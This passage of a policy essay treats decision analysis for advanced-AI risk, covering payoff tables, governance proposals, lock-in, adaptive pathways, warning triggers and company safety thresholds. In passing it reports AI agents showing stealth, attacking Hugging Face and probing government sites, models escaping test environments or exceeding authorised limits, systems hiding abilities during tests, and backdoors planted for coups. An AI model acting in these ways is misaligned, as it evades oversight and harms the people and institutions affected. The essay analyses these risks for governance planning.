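Engineering tools could supply other parts of a model. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) reviews several, including fault trees, which trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. It finds that people working on AI use such tools in a fragmented way.

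*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes software that would generate tens of thousands of scenarios for think tanks to test their policies against. Its author knows of nobody doing this for AI governance. The post compares the method to testing a strategy for the board game Othello on billions of simulated games. But Othello has fixed, public rules, whereas a simulation of a blockade of Taiwan needs rules for how governments would react. If those rules are wrong, running more simulations won't help. The author also warns that think tanks using the same model could all make the same mistake.

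Role-playing exercises avoid some of this difficulty because real people decide how to react. According to Girven, a RAND team has run 52 of them, based on nine AI crises and taking more than 1,400 hours of players' time. That is far too few to search thousands of combinations of assumptions. The exercises show what people would want to do in a crisis, but not whether it would work.

### A small version by hand

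Planners can do part of the analysis without a computer. The payoff table in the previous section scored three plans in three worlds: one where control is hard, one where power concentrates and one where change is gradual. All the figures in this example are invented.

Let *p* be the probability that control is hard, and hold the probability that power concentrates at 20 per cent. The probability of gradual change is then 0.8 − *p*. Multiplying each plan's scores by these probabilities gives the expected values:

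- Press ahead: 0*p* + (0.2 × 40) + 90(0.8 − *p*) = 80 − 90*p*
- Proceed past tests: 30*p* + (0.2 × 60) + 75(0.8 − *p*) = 72 − 45*p*
- Stop: 60*p* + (0.2 × 45) + 35(0.8 − *p*) = 37 + 25*p*

Pressing ahead and proceeding past tests are equally good when 80 − 90*p* = 72 − 45*p*, so *p* is 17.8 per cent. Proceeding past tests and stopping are equally good when 72 − 45*p* = 37 + 25*p*, so *p* is 50 per cent.

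A plan can be slightly worse than the best one without being a bad choice. Suppose officials say that a plan fails if its expected value is more than 10 units below the best plan's.

| Plan (all figures invented) | Best when *p* is | Fails when *p* is |
|---|---|---|
| Press ahead | Below 17.8% | Above 40% |
| Proceed past tests | 17.8% to 50% | Above 64.3% |
| Stop | Above 50% | Below 35.7% |

Proceeding past tests is acceptable over the widest range, so the officials look for what else could make it fail. Its score of 30 when control is hard is based on the tests catching many of the dangerous systems. If the tests miss most of them and the score is only 10, the plan is best only when *p* is between 32 and 38.9 per cent, and it fails above 50 per cent. If the score is below about 6.4, some other plan is better at every value of *p*. Poor tests do little harm when *p* is low, so the danger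 comes from combining them with a high chance that control is hard.

The officials can then revise the plan. Suppose better tests would raise the score from 10 back to 30 if control is hard, but running them would take 2 units off the score in every world. The tests would change the expected score by 20*p* − 2, so they are worth running if *p* is above 10 per cent.

Officials may find thresholds easier to discuss than exact probabilities because many disagreements do not affect the choice. With the original scores, someone who thinks *p* is 1 per cent and someone who thinks it is 15 per cent should both press ahead. People who say 15 and 20 per cent are closer together, but they should choose different plans, so it is worth finding out why they disagree.

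Thresholds helped in 2007, when the US Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance. RAND tested thousands of combinations of 17 assumptions to find out whether the guarantee would save taxpayers money. The two assumptions that mattered most were the chance of an attack causing more than $40 billion of losses (about twice the losses on 11 September 2001) and how much a future Congress would pay property owners who had no insurance.

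The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office had assumed that Congress would pay these owners nothing, and concluded that the guarantee would cost taxpayers money. At almost any other level of payment, the guarantee would save them money. Nobody could predict exactly what a future Congress would pay, but members could judge whether it would pay nothing after such an attack. Congress renewed the guarantee. Lempert and colleagues say the analysis contributed significantly to the debate, though they are describing RAND's own work.

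A threshold is only as reliable as the other assumptions behind it. If the chance that power concentrates were 40 per cent instead of 20, pressing ahead would be best only when *p* was below 2.2 per cent. Officials should therefore publish the scores with the threshold and show how much the threshold moves when each score changes.

### Where real proposals are most vulnerable

People usually design a plan for the future they expect. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, in *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, sort these expectations into three groups. Under the "dominance" doctrine, the first country or company to build superintelligence will control it and be able to overpower everyone else. Under the "extinction" doctrine, superintelligence would be just as powerful, but humanity will lose control of it. Under the "replacement" doctrine, AI will take over much of people's work without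 overturning the economy or the balance of power between countries. Many experts hold a mixture of these views. A plan designed for one of these futures should also be tested against the other two.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares four courses that governments might take. Barnett and Scher work on governance at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and think AI development is currently heading for catastrophe. They want countries to build an "off switch", meaning the technology, laws and institutions needed to stop dangerous AI work anywhere in the world. Countries would later use it to halt work on the most advanced AI, perhaps for decades, until researchers had good reason to think it was safe to resume. Barnett and Scher hope that people who doubt the danger will also support building the switch, since doing so doesn't commit anyone to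 using it.

Barnett and Scher's plan would be weakened most if governments couldn't detect secret projects. Training the most advanced systems takes many thousands of specialised chips, which inspectors can look for. If better algorithms greatly reduced that number, careful countries might stop while reckless ones carried on undetected. They list future computing requirements among the most important questions for research.

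Another of their four courses is light-touch regulation, which leaves private companies in charge, much as they are now. It relies on defences keeping up with attacks as powerful models spread. They doubt that defences will keep up, partly because biological weapons seem easier to make than to defend against. Countries could also threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects to force everyone to go slowly. This would fail if one country could gain a decisive lead before its rivals noticed.

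The last of the four is a US national project, in which the government would race to build superintelligence before any rival. Barnett and Scher oppose the idea, which they trace to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. According to Amadori and colleagues, some people who hold the dominance doctrine want a coalition of democracies to win the race so that it could use its lead to persuade other countries to accept limits on AI, without attacking them. These people consider losing to China worse than taking part in the race, though they don't claim the democracies are sure to win.

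A national project could fail because spies stole the technology or a rival started a war to stop it. The most damaging failure would be to win the race and then lose control of the system, because no country would benefit. Racing makes this more likely, since a country with a lead of a few months has little time to investigate warning signs.

People who want fast development for its benefits point to faster medical research, better education and strong economic growth, and the boldest expect AI to double the human lifespan. They rely on the same assumption that developers will learn to control these systems in time. If developers don't, people may not live to enjoy any of the benefits. The case for fast development also depends on the benefits reaching most people. Amadori and colleagues describe a worry called the "intelligence curse", by analogy with oil-rich countries. A government that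 gets its wealth from machines may have less reason to educate its citizens or protect their freedom, because it no longer needs their work.

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, call for an international treaty against superintelligence. Its first article would forbid countries from developing superintelligence "by any means" or permitting work that brings it materially closer. Signatories would also have to help, or at least not hinder, reasonable efforts to stop countries that hadn't signed.

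*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) breaks the book's argument into four claims: current techniques can produce superintelligence, its aims will conflict with human survival, it will be able to overpower people, and they will get no second chance. The argument needs all four, so if someone gave each claim an 84 per cent chance of being true, assuming the ones before it, the whole argument would have about a 50 per cent chance. With the invented scores above, that is just enough to make stopping the best plan, so a person can support a ban without being nearly certain that the book is right.

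Even if all four claims are true, it doesn't follow that a treaty is the best response or that countries need it now. Barrett and colleagues find that the book argues these two points far less fully than the four claims. The treaty would be weakened most if a powerful country refused to join and nobody could stop it without a major war. The book's argument also concerns current techniques, while the ban covers superintelligence built by any means. If researchers found a much safer technique, the ban would still cover it even though the argument no longer applied.

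In "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread through the economy over decades. They recommend resilience, which means helping society withstand harm and recover from it. They are wary of restricting who can build AI, because that could leave a few organisations in control. Resilience suits dangers such as fraud and ordinary cyberattacks, where people can repair the damage and learn from early cases. It would work least well if nobody could recover from the first serious failure. That is more likely if AI starts to improve itself quickly, the point on which the AI Futures Project disagrees with them most.

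Resilience can also be useful to people with other expectations. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) argues that resilience should be a core part of a country's strategy for competing in AI.

### What "robust" measures cost

Officials who can't agree on which future is coming may look for measures that seem useful in all of them, such as transparency, outside testing, security and emergency preparation. These measures still have downsides in futures where they aren't needed. In the invented payoff table, testing scores 30 units more than pressing ahead if AI is hard to control, but 15 less if change is gradual.

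To use invented numbers again, a measure that gives up 1 unit in every future and gains 20 in those where it is needed is worth having if the chance of needing it is above 5 per cent. But ten such measures would together give up 10 units if change were gradual, two-thirds of what the whole testing plan gives up. They might gain much less than 200 units when needed, because several could prevent the same accident.

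*Transparency* rules would make developers report what their systems can do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends that AI companies track how much of their own research AI is doing, which it considers the most relevant early sign of rapid progress. It also notes that companies may not want to share the results, because of competition and the risk of regulation. If progress is slow, the main downsides are paperwork and some lost trade secrets. In a close race, news that one company had automated its research could make the others hurry. Confidential reports to a government would reduce that danger, but the public would then have to trust officials to act on them.

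*Outside testing* delays safe systems as well as dangerous ones. Testers must also keep writing new tests, because AI systems often reach top scores on the leading ones within two years. A good result can also give false confidence. Barrett and colleagues imagined a robotics company deciding whether to let a Google DeepMind model write its software. Google DeepMind had published an argument that the model could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims. But the argument covered only use inside Google, with Google's oversight, and reviewers took "severe" to mean more than $1 billion of damage. The robotics company wanted to keep losses below $10 million and lacked that oversight, so the argument was of little use to it.

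Arguments that a system is unable to do harm may also fail as systems improve. Barrett and colleagues cite the stealth that OpenAI's agents showed in a 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Without such arguments, testers would have to show that people could contain a capable system, which is harder.

Security protects AI models and research methods from theft. Companies have commercial reasons to want some of it even if AI has little effect on the world. Stricter security slows down their staff and makes it harder for outside researchers to look for faults. A strict standard would also concentrate power if only the largest companies could afford to meet it.

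*Emergency preparation* covers plans and equipment for a crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which players advised the US president during a massive cyberattack and later learned that AI agents beyond anyone's control had caused it. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They wanted experts who could analyse such an attack quickly, backup systems for vital services, and a plan for finding and shutting down compromised machines.

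If no AI ever escaped control, backup systems would still help in an ordinary cyberattack, but a team trained only to fight runaway AI might have nothing to do. The power to shut down other people's machines could do harm in any future, because a government might use it against its opponents. The exercises are a good way to discover which preparations are missing, but not to judge whether they are worth making, because every player faced the crisis that the preparations were meant for.

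### When reducing one danger increases another

Barnett and Scher rate their four courses by how much of each danger would remain. The ratings are their own judgements.

| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-touch regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
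| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The halt does at least as well as the other courses on every danger, but the ratings are for a halt that works. A government can only attempt a halt, and the table has no rating for an attempt that collapses after some countries have stopped. The table also leaves out the benefits of AI, although Barnett and Scher list their slower arrival as a drawback of a halt.

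A national AI project can reduce one danger while increasing another. Keeping the most powerful AI in one place makes it harder for terrorists to get, but also gives enormous power to the few people who control it. Centralising development could end the race between American companies and let one authority enforce precautions, but it could also start a more dangerous race between countries. Amadori and colleagues also warn of "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence uses it to take over the government. An engineer could prepare for this by hiding a backdoor in the system, and ordinary political checks might be too weak to stop the coup.

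The payoff table lets planners compare the two dangers. Under the testing plan, the world where control is hard scores 45 units less than the world where change is gradual, and the world where power concentrates scores 15 less. If centralising development makes the first world one percentage point less likely, the expected score rises by 0.45 units. Centralising then improves the expected score overall if it makes concentrated power less than three points more likely. If concentrated power meant a cruel and permanent dictatorship, the testing plan might score only 30 in that world too, and centralising would have to add less than one point of that risk for each point of control risk it removed. These figures are invented, but officials who propose a national project should say how much extra risk of concentrated power they would accept.

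An off switch involves a similar trade-off. Inspectors who can find and stop dangerous AI projects anywhere could also help an authoritarian government control its citizens. Barnett and Scher accept this risk and think careful design and shared enforcement by several countries can reduce it. But shared enforcement may also slow the response to an emergency.

If countries keep one another's AI projects slow by threatening sabotage, better security can undermine that deterrence, because each country must be able to see what its rivals are doing and interfere in time. Security then has to keep out terrorists while still letting in rival governments. A company that makes its data centres impossible to penetrate might prevent a theft but also give a rival country a reason to attack before the work is finished.

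Countries may also misread one another because they expect different futures. A government that holds the dominance doctrine might take extreme measures to stop a foreign AI project. If the other country holds the replacement doctrine, it will probably see those measures as an unprovoked attack on an ordinary industry. When planners test a national project, or even a new security rule, they should therefore consider what rival governments might think it is for.

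## Acting in stages and keeping choices open

Officials who have tested a plan and fixed its weaknesses still have to decide what to do first. They can't do everything at once, and some opportunities will disappear while they work on other things.

Suppose a government can deal with one problem a year (the figures are invented). AI-assisted fraud does 10 units of harm a year until the government deals with it. A badly drafted rule about who commands military AI does only 3 units of harm a year, but nobody will be able to change it after this year, because the AI systems will enforce it. If the government starts with fraud, the rule will do 150 units of harm over 50 years. If it starts with the rule, the delay adds only 10 units of harm from another year of fraud. The government should therefore fix the rule first, even though it does less harm each year.

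The order should depend on how much would be lost by delaying work on each problem, not just on whether the harm is permanent. If the rule caused a loss of 0.1 units a year, the total would be 5 units over the 50 years, and the government should start with fraud. Precautions against extinction and dystopian lock-in often belong early in a plan because both are permanent, even if other problems do more damage this year.

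### How an order could become permanent

Political orders have so far been temporary because rulers die, their heirs want different things, rivals invade and new technologies upset old arrangements. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could remove these causes of change. They count a feature of society as locked in once the uncertainty about its long-run form has fallen sharply. Society may keep changing after that, but far fewer long-run outcomes remain possible.

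Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay by MacAskill, sets out their argument in four steps. Imagine a dominant country or alliance that wants to preserve a constitution indefinitely:

1. It trains an AI to understand the constitution and to want to enforce it.
2. It designs every military and police AI to obey the constitution, and to stop anyone from building AIs that don't.
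3. It stores copies of the first AI in many places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all.
4. It reloads the original from time to time to check that later versions haven't drifted. MacAskill compares this to asking Madison and Hamilton what the US Constitution means instead of asking the Supreme Court.

Two rival countries could do the same with a treaty, if each could verify that the other's AIs were loyal to it.

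MacAskill also describes other ways today's powerful people could control the distant future. They might stop ageing or copy their minds into computers. If Stalin could have copied his mind, he could have staffed the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Rulers might also choose the preferences of AI citizens, and perhaps of children. They would then hardly need surveillance, because nobody would want to rebel. Some people might alter their own minds so that no evidence could shake their religion or their loyalty to a party.

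Outside shocks could become rarer too. Once people have invented nearly everything possible, new technology will stop unseating the powerful. A world government would have no foreign rivals. If star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, whoever claims them first could keep them. MacAskill thinks the race to claim them could begin surprisingly soon, because sending small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies, would take only minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output.

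A regime wouldn't need all of these tools at the start. It might be confident of holding power for ten years, use that time to secure the next 20, and then use those to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Whether it ends in permanence depends on how fast the danger to the regime shrinks. Suppose the regime has a 10 per cent chance of falling in each period. It then has a 35 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, which add up to 10,230 years, and it will almost certainly fall in the end. But if the chance of falling halves each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, the regime has about an 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever. (These percentages are invented.)

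MacAskill thinks extinction is less special than people suppose when they argue that only its effects on the distant future are predictable and that the effects of everything else eventually fade. If people died out and most other mammals survived, he gives better than even odds that another species would build a civilisation. He also gives about even odds that aliens would settle this part of the universe if no civilisation from Earth did. If both chances are 50 per cent, there is a 25 per cent chance that human extinction would leave the region empty. Someone who considers all civilisations equally good should then value preventing extinction 75 per cent less than if it were certain to leave the region empty. MacAskill expects the variance in the future's value, a measure of how widely it could differ, to fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or an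 AI takeover.

That estimate is a personal judgement, and some people who share his general view doubt this part of it. The Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* names lock-in as a weak point in its author's own case for the importance of this century, and calls his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since made the argument at much greater length, but nobody has yet seen the mechanism it describes at work.

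The first of the four steps looks weakest. It requires a ruler to make an AI pursue a fixed goal reliably for a very long time, and researchers don't yet know how to do that with highly capable systems. If control is hard, would-be dictators will fail at it too, although an AI that escaped them might entrench its own aims instead. The constitution would also have to cover situations its drafters never imagined, and copies of the drafters might disagree about those.

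A planner can take the danger seriously without believing that a regime could last a million years. A regime that lasted 200 years would outlive everyone it harmed today. If MacAskill is right about escape velocity, the best time to prevent such a regime is before it has secured its first decade in power.

### First actions, signposts and triggers

Acting early is risky when officials don't know which future is coming, since an expensive precaution may turn out to be useless. Water engineers face the same problem with rising seas, and some deal with it by deciding in stages. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) describes a plan that combines a long-term vision, actions to take now, and a framework for choosing later actions.

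The framework needs signposts and triggers. A signpost is an observation that shows which scenario is unfolding, and a trigger is the level at which the plan changes. *Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways (DAPP)* (Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel, 2019) starts from the adaptation tipping point, where an action stops meeting its goal. Planners draw the possible sequences of actions like a metro map. Each line is an action and ends where that action stops working, and the stations show where planners can switch to another action.

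London's flood defences are a working example. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, closes to keep out dangerously high tides. The wider plan for the estuary benefits 1.42 million people, according to the Environment Agency, the public body in charge of it. As the sea rises, the barrier has to close more often. The agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that this prevents engineers from maintaining it properly, which may make it less reliable. Frequent closures also harm water quality and hold up ships.

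Nobody knows how fast the sea will rise. University of Southampton's *Thames Estuary report highlights changes over decade* (2021) puts the rise at up to 1.15 metres by 2100 in a scenario of severe climate change. Flood defences built for the average rise might leave London exposed, but building for the worst case immediately might waste billions of pounds. In 2012, the Environment Agency and its partners instead adopted a set of pathways and rules for switching between them, which the agency's *Thames Estuary 2100* (2021) describes. Together, the pathways can cope with a rise of more than 4 metres.

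An early step is to raise the river walls upstream of the barrier. The gates can then stay open during higher tides, which delays London's need for bigger defences. Climate London's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) gives a numerical trigger for another step. Engineers raise the downstream defences once the water level with a one-in-a-thousand chance of occurring in any year exceeds 5.24 metres at Southend, near the river's mouth. The seven options for the end of the century include improving the present barrier and building a new one. The agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the whole plan every ten.

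The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* describes the plan's first full update, which moved the deadline for the upstream walls from 2065 to 2050 and the deadline for choosing an end-of-century option from 2050 to 2040. The update also confirmed that all the replacement options should stay open until 2040.

This is encouraging but limited evidence that the method works. London hasn't yet made its most expensive choice. Haasnoot and her co-authors tried the method on the Rhine delta and concluded only that it was worth testing and using further.

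### A short pathway plan for AI

AI is harder to plan for than changes in sea level, which are easy to measure with a tide gauge. Experts disagree about how to measure an AI system's abilities, and a capable system might hide them when it is being tested. AI can also change much faster than a coastline.

A trigger has to leave enough time to act, so the speed of change matters. If the sea rises by 1 centimetre a year and new walls take 15 years to build, work must start while the water is still 15 centimetres below the danger level. If a dangerous AI ability doubles every four months and a government needs a year to respond, the government would have to act when the ability was at an eighth of the dangerous level, and many people would still see nothing to worry about.

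The table gives a short plan of this kind for a government that wants to keep AI under control without giving up its benefits.

| Signpost | Trigger (all invented) | Prepared next action | What has to exist first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of a developer's AI research that AI does unsupervised | 20% at any developer | Large training runs need approval from outside inspectors | A reporting law and trained inspectors |
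| AI systems breaking out of their test environments | Two serious cases in a year | The developer stops training until inspectors approve its repairs | A legal power to stop training, and a way to check that it has stopped |
| Concentration of computing power | One organisation controls half of what the leading developers use | The legislature limits its military and police contracts | Records of who owns the chips |
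| Progress on independent tests | No real improvement for two years | Officials relax the approval rules and move staff to ordinary harms | An expiry date in the law |

The last column contains the first actions. None of them commits the government to stopping AI, but without them the government could be unprepared when a trigger is reached. The last row guards against officials only ever tightening the rules. Haasnoot, Warren and Kwakkel allow for this with "opportunity tipping points", at which new and better actions become possible.

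The first signpost is close to the measure the RAND review recommended that companies track. Apollo Research, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, wants the government to receive reports on it, the blogger Zvi writes in *Being Against Handoverism*.

### What a warning is worth

Setting up signposts costs money, and while a government waits for them, people will die of diseases that AI might have cured. The payoff table from the earlier sections, in which a government can press ahead, proceed past tests or stop, can show how much a warning would be worth. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that control is hard, a 20 per cent chance that power concentrates and a 60 per cent chance that change is gradual. (The odds, the scores and the warning system below are invented.) If the government has to choose one plan now and keep it, proceeding past tests has the highest expected value, at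 63, compared with 62 for pressing ahead and 42 for stopping.

Now suppose a warning system will report before the government has to choose. The system raises an alarm 80 per cent of the time if control is hard, and raises a false alarm 10 per cent of the time in the other two worlds. The chance of an alarm is then (0.2 × 0.8) + (0.8 × 0.1), or 24 per cent. An alarm raises the chance that control is hard from 20 per cent to about 67 per cent (0.16 ÷ 0.24). If there is no alarm, the chance falls to about 5 per cent.

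| Report | Chance | Press ahead | Proceed past tests | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 24% | 25.8 | 43.8 | 52.5 |
| No alarm | 76% | 73.4 | 69.1 | 38.7 |

The government should stop after an alarm and press ahead otherwise. This policy has an expected value of (0.24 × 52.5) + (0.76 × 73.4), or 68.4, which is 5.4 more than the best fixed plan. If waiting for the report would lower every score by more than 5.4 units, the government shouldn't wait. A perfect warning system would let it choose the best plan in every world, for an expected value of 78.

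Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until more is known. If the government pressed ahead at once and could never turn back, it would get 62 units. Keeping all three plans available until the report arrives is worth 6.4 units more.

The higher average comes with a 4 per cent chance of extinction, from cases where control is hard, the warning system misses this and the government presses ahead. A cautious government could reasonably prefer to proceed through tests when the system gives no warning. That avoids extinction in these cases and still has an expected value of 65.1, which is higher than with no warning system.

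If the false-alarm rate rose above about 18 per cent, the government should respond to an alarm by proceeding past tests instead of stopping.

### Warnings that come too late

All of this assumes the report arrives while the government can still change course. Even a perfect warning adds nothing after that. If the report had only a 50% chance of arriving in time, and the government had to keep its testing plan when the report came late, the imperfect system would add 2.7 units instead of 5.4.

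In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026), a former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, estimates a 50 per cent chance of extinction. He says this estimate isn't precise and reflects several basic disagreements that researchers haven't resolved. He doesn't expect them to do so before it is too late to change course, and he wants developers to pause now.

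*Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*, an interview from 2026, gives one reason why good evidence might come late. While AI systems are less capable than people, people can usually judge their work and correct their mistakes. Once systems surpass people, AI will increasingly supply the feedback that trains its successors, so experience with weaker systems may reveal little about stronger ones. In the invented example, if the warning system detected only 30 per cent of the cases where control is hard, it would add at most 0.3 units.

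But researchers can learn something useful without settling their disagreements. According to Главред's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества*, Irving doesn't expect the chance of disaster to fall below 10 per cent or rise above 90 before people know the outcome, but that range still allows large changes. On the thresholds worked out earlier, if the chance that control is hard fell from 55 to 15 per cent, the best plan would change from stopping to pressing ahead.

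His strongest point is that developers can resume after a pause if control turns out to be easy, but if they press ahead and control turns out to be hard, it will be too late to act on the evidence. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, gives a related reason why slowing down now is probably right: people don't yet have the security, institutions and risk management they would need to slow down later, when it might matter most. Slowing down now would give people time for the items in the last column of the pathway table.

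wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, doubts that developers could start again so easily. The essay, by a user of the forum LessWrong, attributes AI's recent speed largely to a surge of investment. Investors frighten easily, so a pause would probably turn into a long slump. After that, only the gradual improvement of computer chips would move AI forward. This is a fair warning that a pause could last far longer than its supporters intend, and many people alive today would lose their chance of longer lives. Even so, by the essay's own account chips would keep improving, so a later generation could probably still build advanced AI.

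People may also receive a warning in time and fail to act on it. Prospect's *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* draws on the philosopher Günther Anders, who argued after Hiroshima that people can build things whose consequences they cannot imagine. They can accept intellectually that everyone might die and still not feel the danger is real. Officials who agree on a response beforehand don't have to rely on everyone becoming frightened at the right moment.

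### Who can rewrite a trigger

AI companies have had their own triggers for several years, and these came under pressure in 2026. *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, an opinion piece in The Business Times, says that nine of the 12 leading companies set thresholds for when a model requires caution, then moved them as competition grew. The Environment Agency also revised its triggers, but in order to act sooner.

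In February 2026, Anthropic removed its promise to pause development if its safeguards weren't good enough, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company could make this change on its own, and the main harm it suffered was to its reputation. Its reasoning has some merit, because a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But a pledge with that exception is least likely to take effect in a close race, when developers have the strongest reasons to neglect safety.

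*Path to Astra* (2026) named GPT-6 Astra as the first OpenAI model to reach "Critical", the company's most serious threshold, for cyberattack abilities. OpenAI began releasing the model two days later, in a version that refuses advanced cyberattack requests. Only a small group of testers would get the full abilities, according to Axios in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The threshold changed the terms of the release but did not prevent it. OpenAI wrote the threshold, judged whether its model had crossed it and chose the response.

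OpenAI also announced a two-week pause in part of its training in August, after agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until the end of the month. In September it paused training of its latest models after further incidents. The Associated Press, in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026), reported that the company would resume only when it was confident that extra safeguards were in place. Reuters then cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

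These decisions show that a company will sometimes give up time and probably revenue for safety. But they were mostly responses to accidents, and OpenAI itself decides when the conditions for resuming have been met, so it could release the shelved model without anyone else's approval.

In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed a partial remedy: independent evaluators would work inside AI companies, the industry would coordinate its pace, and governments would cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Evaluators who see the test results can make it embarrassing for a company to move a threshold quietly, but they can't stop it unless a contract or a law gives them that power. Diário de Notícias' *Se a IA tem uma hipótese em cinco de nos destruir* calls Amodei's proposal a solid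 basis but says one company can't carry it out alone. It argues for a slowdown to allow time for checks for secret AI projects, independent testing for dangerous abilities, and shared monitoring of incidents with plans for a crisis.

The invented example shows why the power to rewrite a trigger matters. Suppose the government presses ahead but relies on developers to stop if the alarm sounds. The chance of extinction is 4 per cent if they always stop and 12 per cent if they ignore half the alarms. Even in the second case, the expected value is 65.2, more than the 63 from the best fixed plan, so comparing expected values alone would not reveal that the risk of extinction had tripled.

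One reason not to leave this power with the companies is that the people who carry most of the risk aren't the ones making the decisions, as the Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz says in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). She compares the situation to that of bankers before the 2008 financial crisis. A law would be harder to change, because a government would have to persuade the legislature and defend the change in public, but this would also make a wrong trigger harder to correct. One solution is to let regulators tighten a trigger quickly but require a public vote of the legislature to loosen it. The rule should still expire after a few years unless the legislature renews it, or it could outlast the danger it was meant for.

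### Preparing for early and late arrival

A planner also has to choose which arrival date to prepare for. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives advanced AI a 25 per cent chance of arriving by 2027, 50 per cent by 2034 and 75 per cent by 2045. The post suggests that it might come late if, for example, computing power runs short from about 2028 or today's methods can't produce some necessary ability, such as continuous learning. These are one commentator's guesses, but forecasts commonly span decades.

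The philosopher Toby Ord argues for planning on broad timelines like this. A government that prepared only for the middle date, 2034, would have little ready if advanced AI arrived in 2027. It might also neglect slow projects that would produce results by 2045, because those results would seem to come too late to be useful.

Some work helps mainly if AI arrives soon, such as protecting today's models from theft or giving existing regulators emergency powers. Other work needs a decade or more, such as training new researchers or negotiating a treaty. In another invented example, early arrival has a 25 per cent chance, each kind of work helps in only one case, and spending four times as much on either does twice as much good. The best split is then in proportion to the squares of the probabilities, or one to nine, so 10 per cent of the money goes to work for early arrival. If early work did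 three times as much good for the same money, perhaps because hardly anyone else was doing it, the best split would be half and half.

This calculation assumes that the government spends the whole budget at once. But it can save the money meant for late arrival until the early dates have passed. Spending on early arrival can't wait, so it should take a larger share of this year's spending than of the total budget. Projects with long lead times are an exception. If a good inspector needs eight years of training, a government that wants inspectors in 2034 has to start training them now.

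### Keeping good futures within reach

Planners who avoid disaster still have to decide what to aim for. Some philosophers propose a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, once reasonably safe, works out what it values before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill's essay "Viatopia", published by Forethought in January 2026, uses the word for a state from which good futures remain reachable. A long reflection is one form viatopia might take.

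Judging by the lock-in mechanisms, such a state would need several groups to share power, because a dictator never has to listen to an opposing argument. People would have to stay free to question the moral views of their time. They would also have to be careful about designing AIs or children to share those views, since moral progress may depend on new generations that see things differently, and put off decisions such as the permanent ownership of other star systems.

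The main objection to waiting is that it can entrench whoever holds power. An authority that can stop everyone from settling space or building new kinds of minds has most of what it needs to rule permanently. It can always say that humanity isn't ready to decide, and each extension of the delay gives it more time to secure another.

Waiting can shift power even if nobody abuses the delay. Suppose, using invented growth rates, that a group owns a tenth of the world's wealth, and that its wealth grows by 10 per cent a year while everyone else's grows by 3 per cent. After 50 years of reflection, the group would own about three-quarters of the world's wealth and be able to buy the result of a debate that began among rough equals.

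A narrower kind of waiting would reduce this danger. An agreement could forbid only a short list of irreversible acts. Several countries could enforce it together, and it could expire on a fixed date unless they all renewed it. MacAskill thinks AI-enforced treaties might suit both sides without lasting indefinitely. AI enforcement might make the expiry date credible, because the AIs would stop enforcing the treaty when it ended, whatever the governments then in power wanted.

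None of these limits would hold if one side were already strong enough to ignore the others. MacAskill also points out that people in power can see giving it up as reckless, since a fascist movement might take over later. Limits on whoever runs the waiting period should therefore be set among the first actions, while several groups are still strong enough to insist on them.

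## Checking whether the exercise was done well

Planners can check how people did the work and ask whether this kind of planning improves decisions at all. The evidence on the second question is thin and partly contradictory. They can't judge a plan by its outcome, because luck can make a careless plan succeed or a careful one fail, and after extinction nobody would be left to judge it.

### The Shell story

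Supporters of scenario planning often cite Shell, which adopted the method in the late 1960s and responded well when oil prices jumped in 1973. Other companies took notice. By 1981, 38 per cent of the Fortune 1000, a list of the largest US companies, reported using scenarios (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*).

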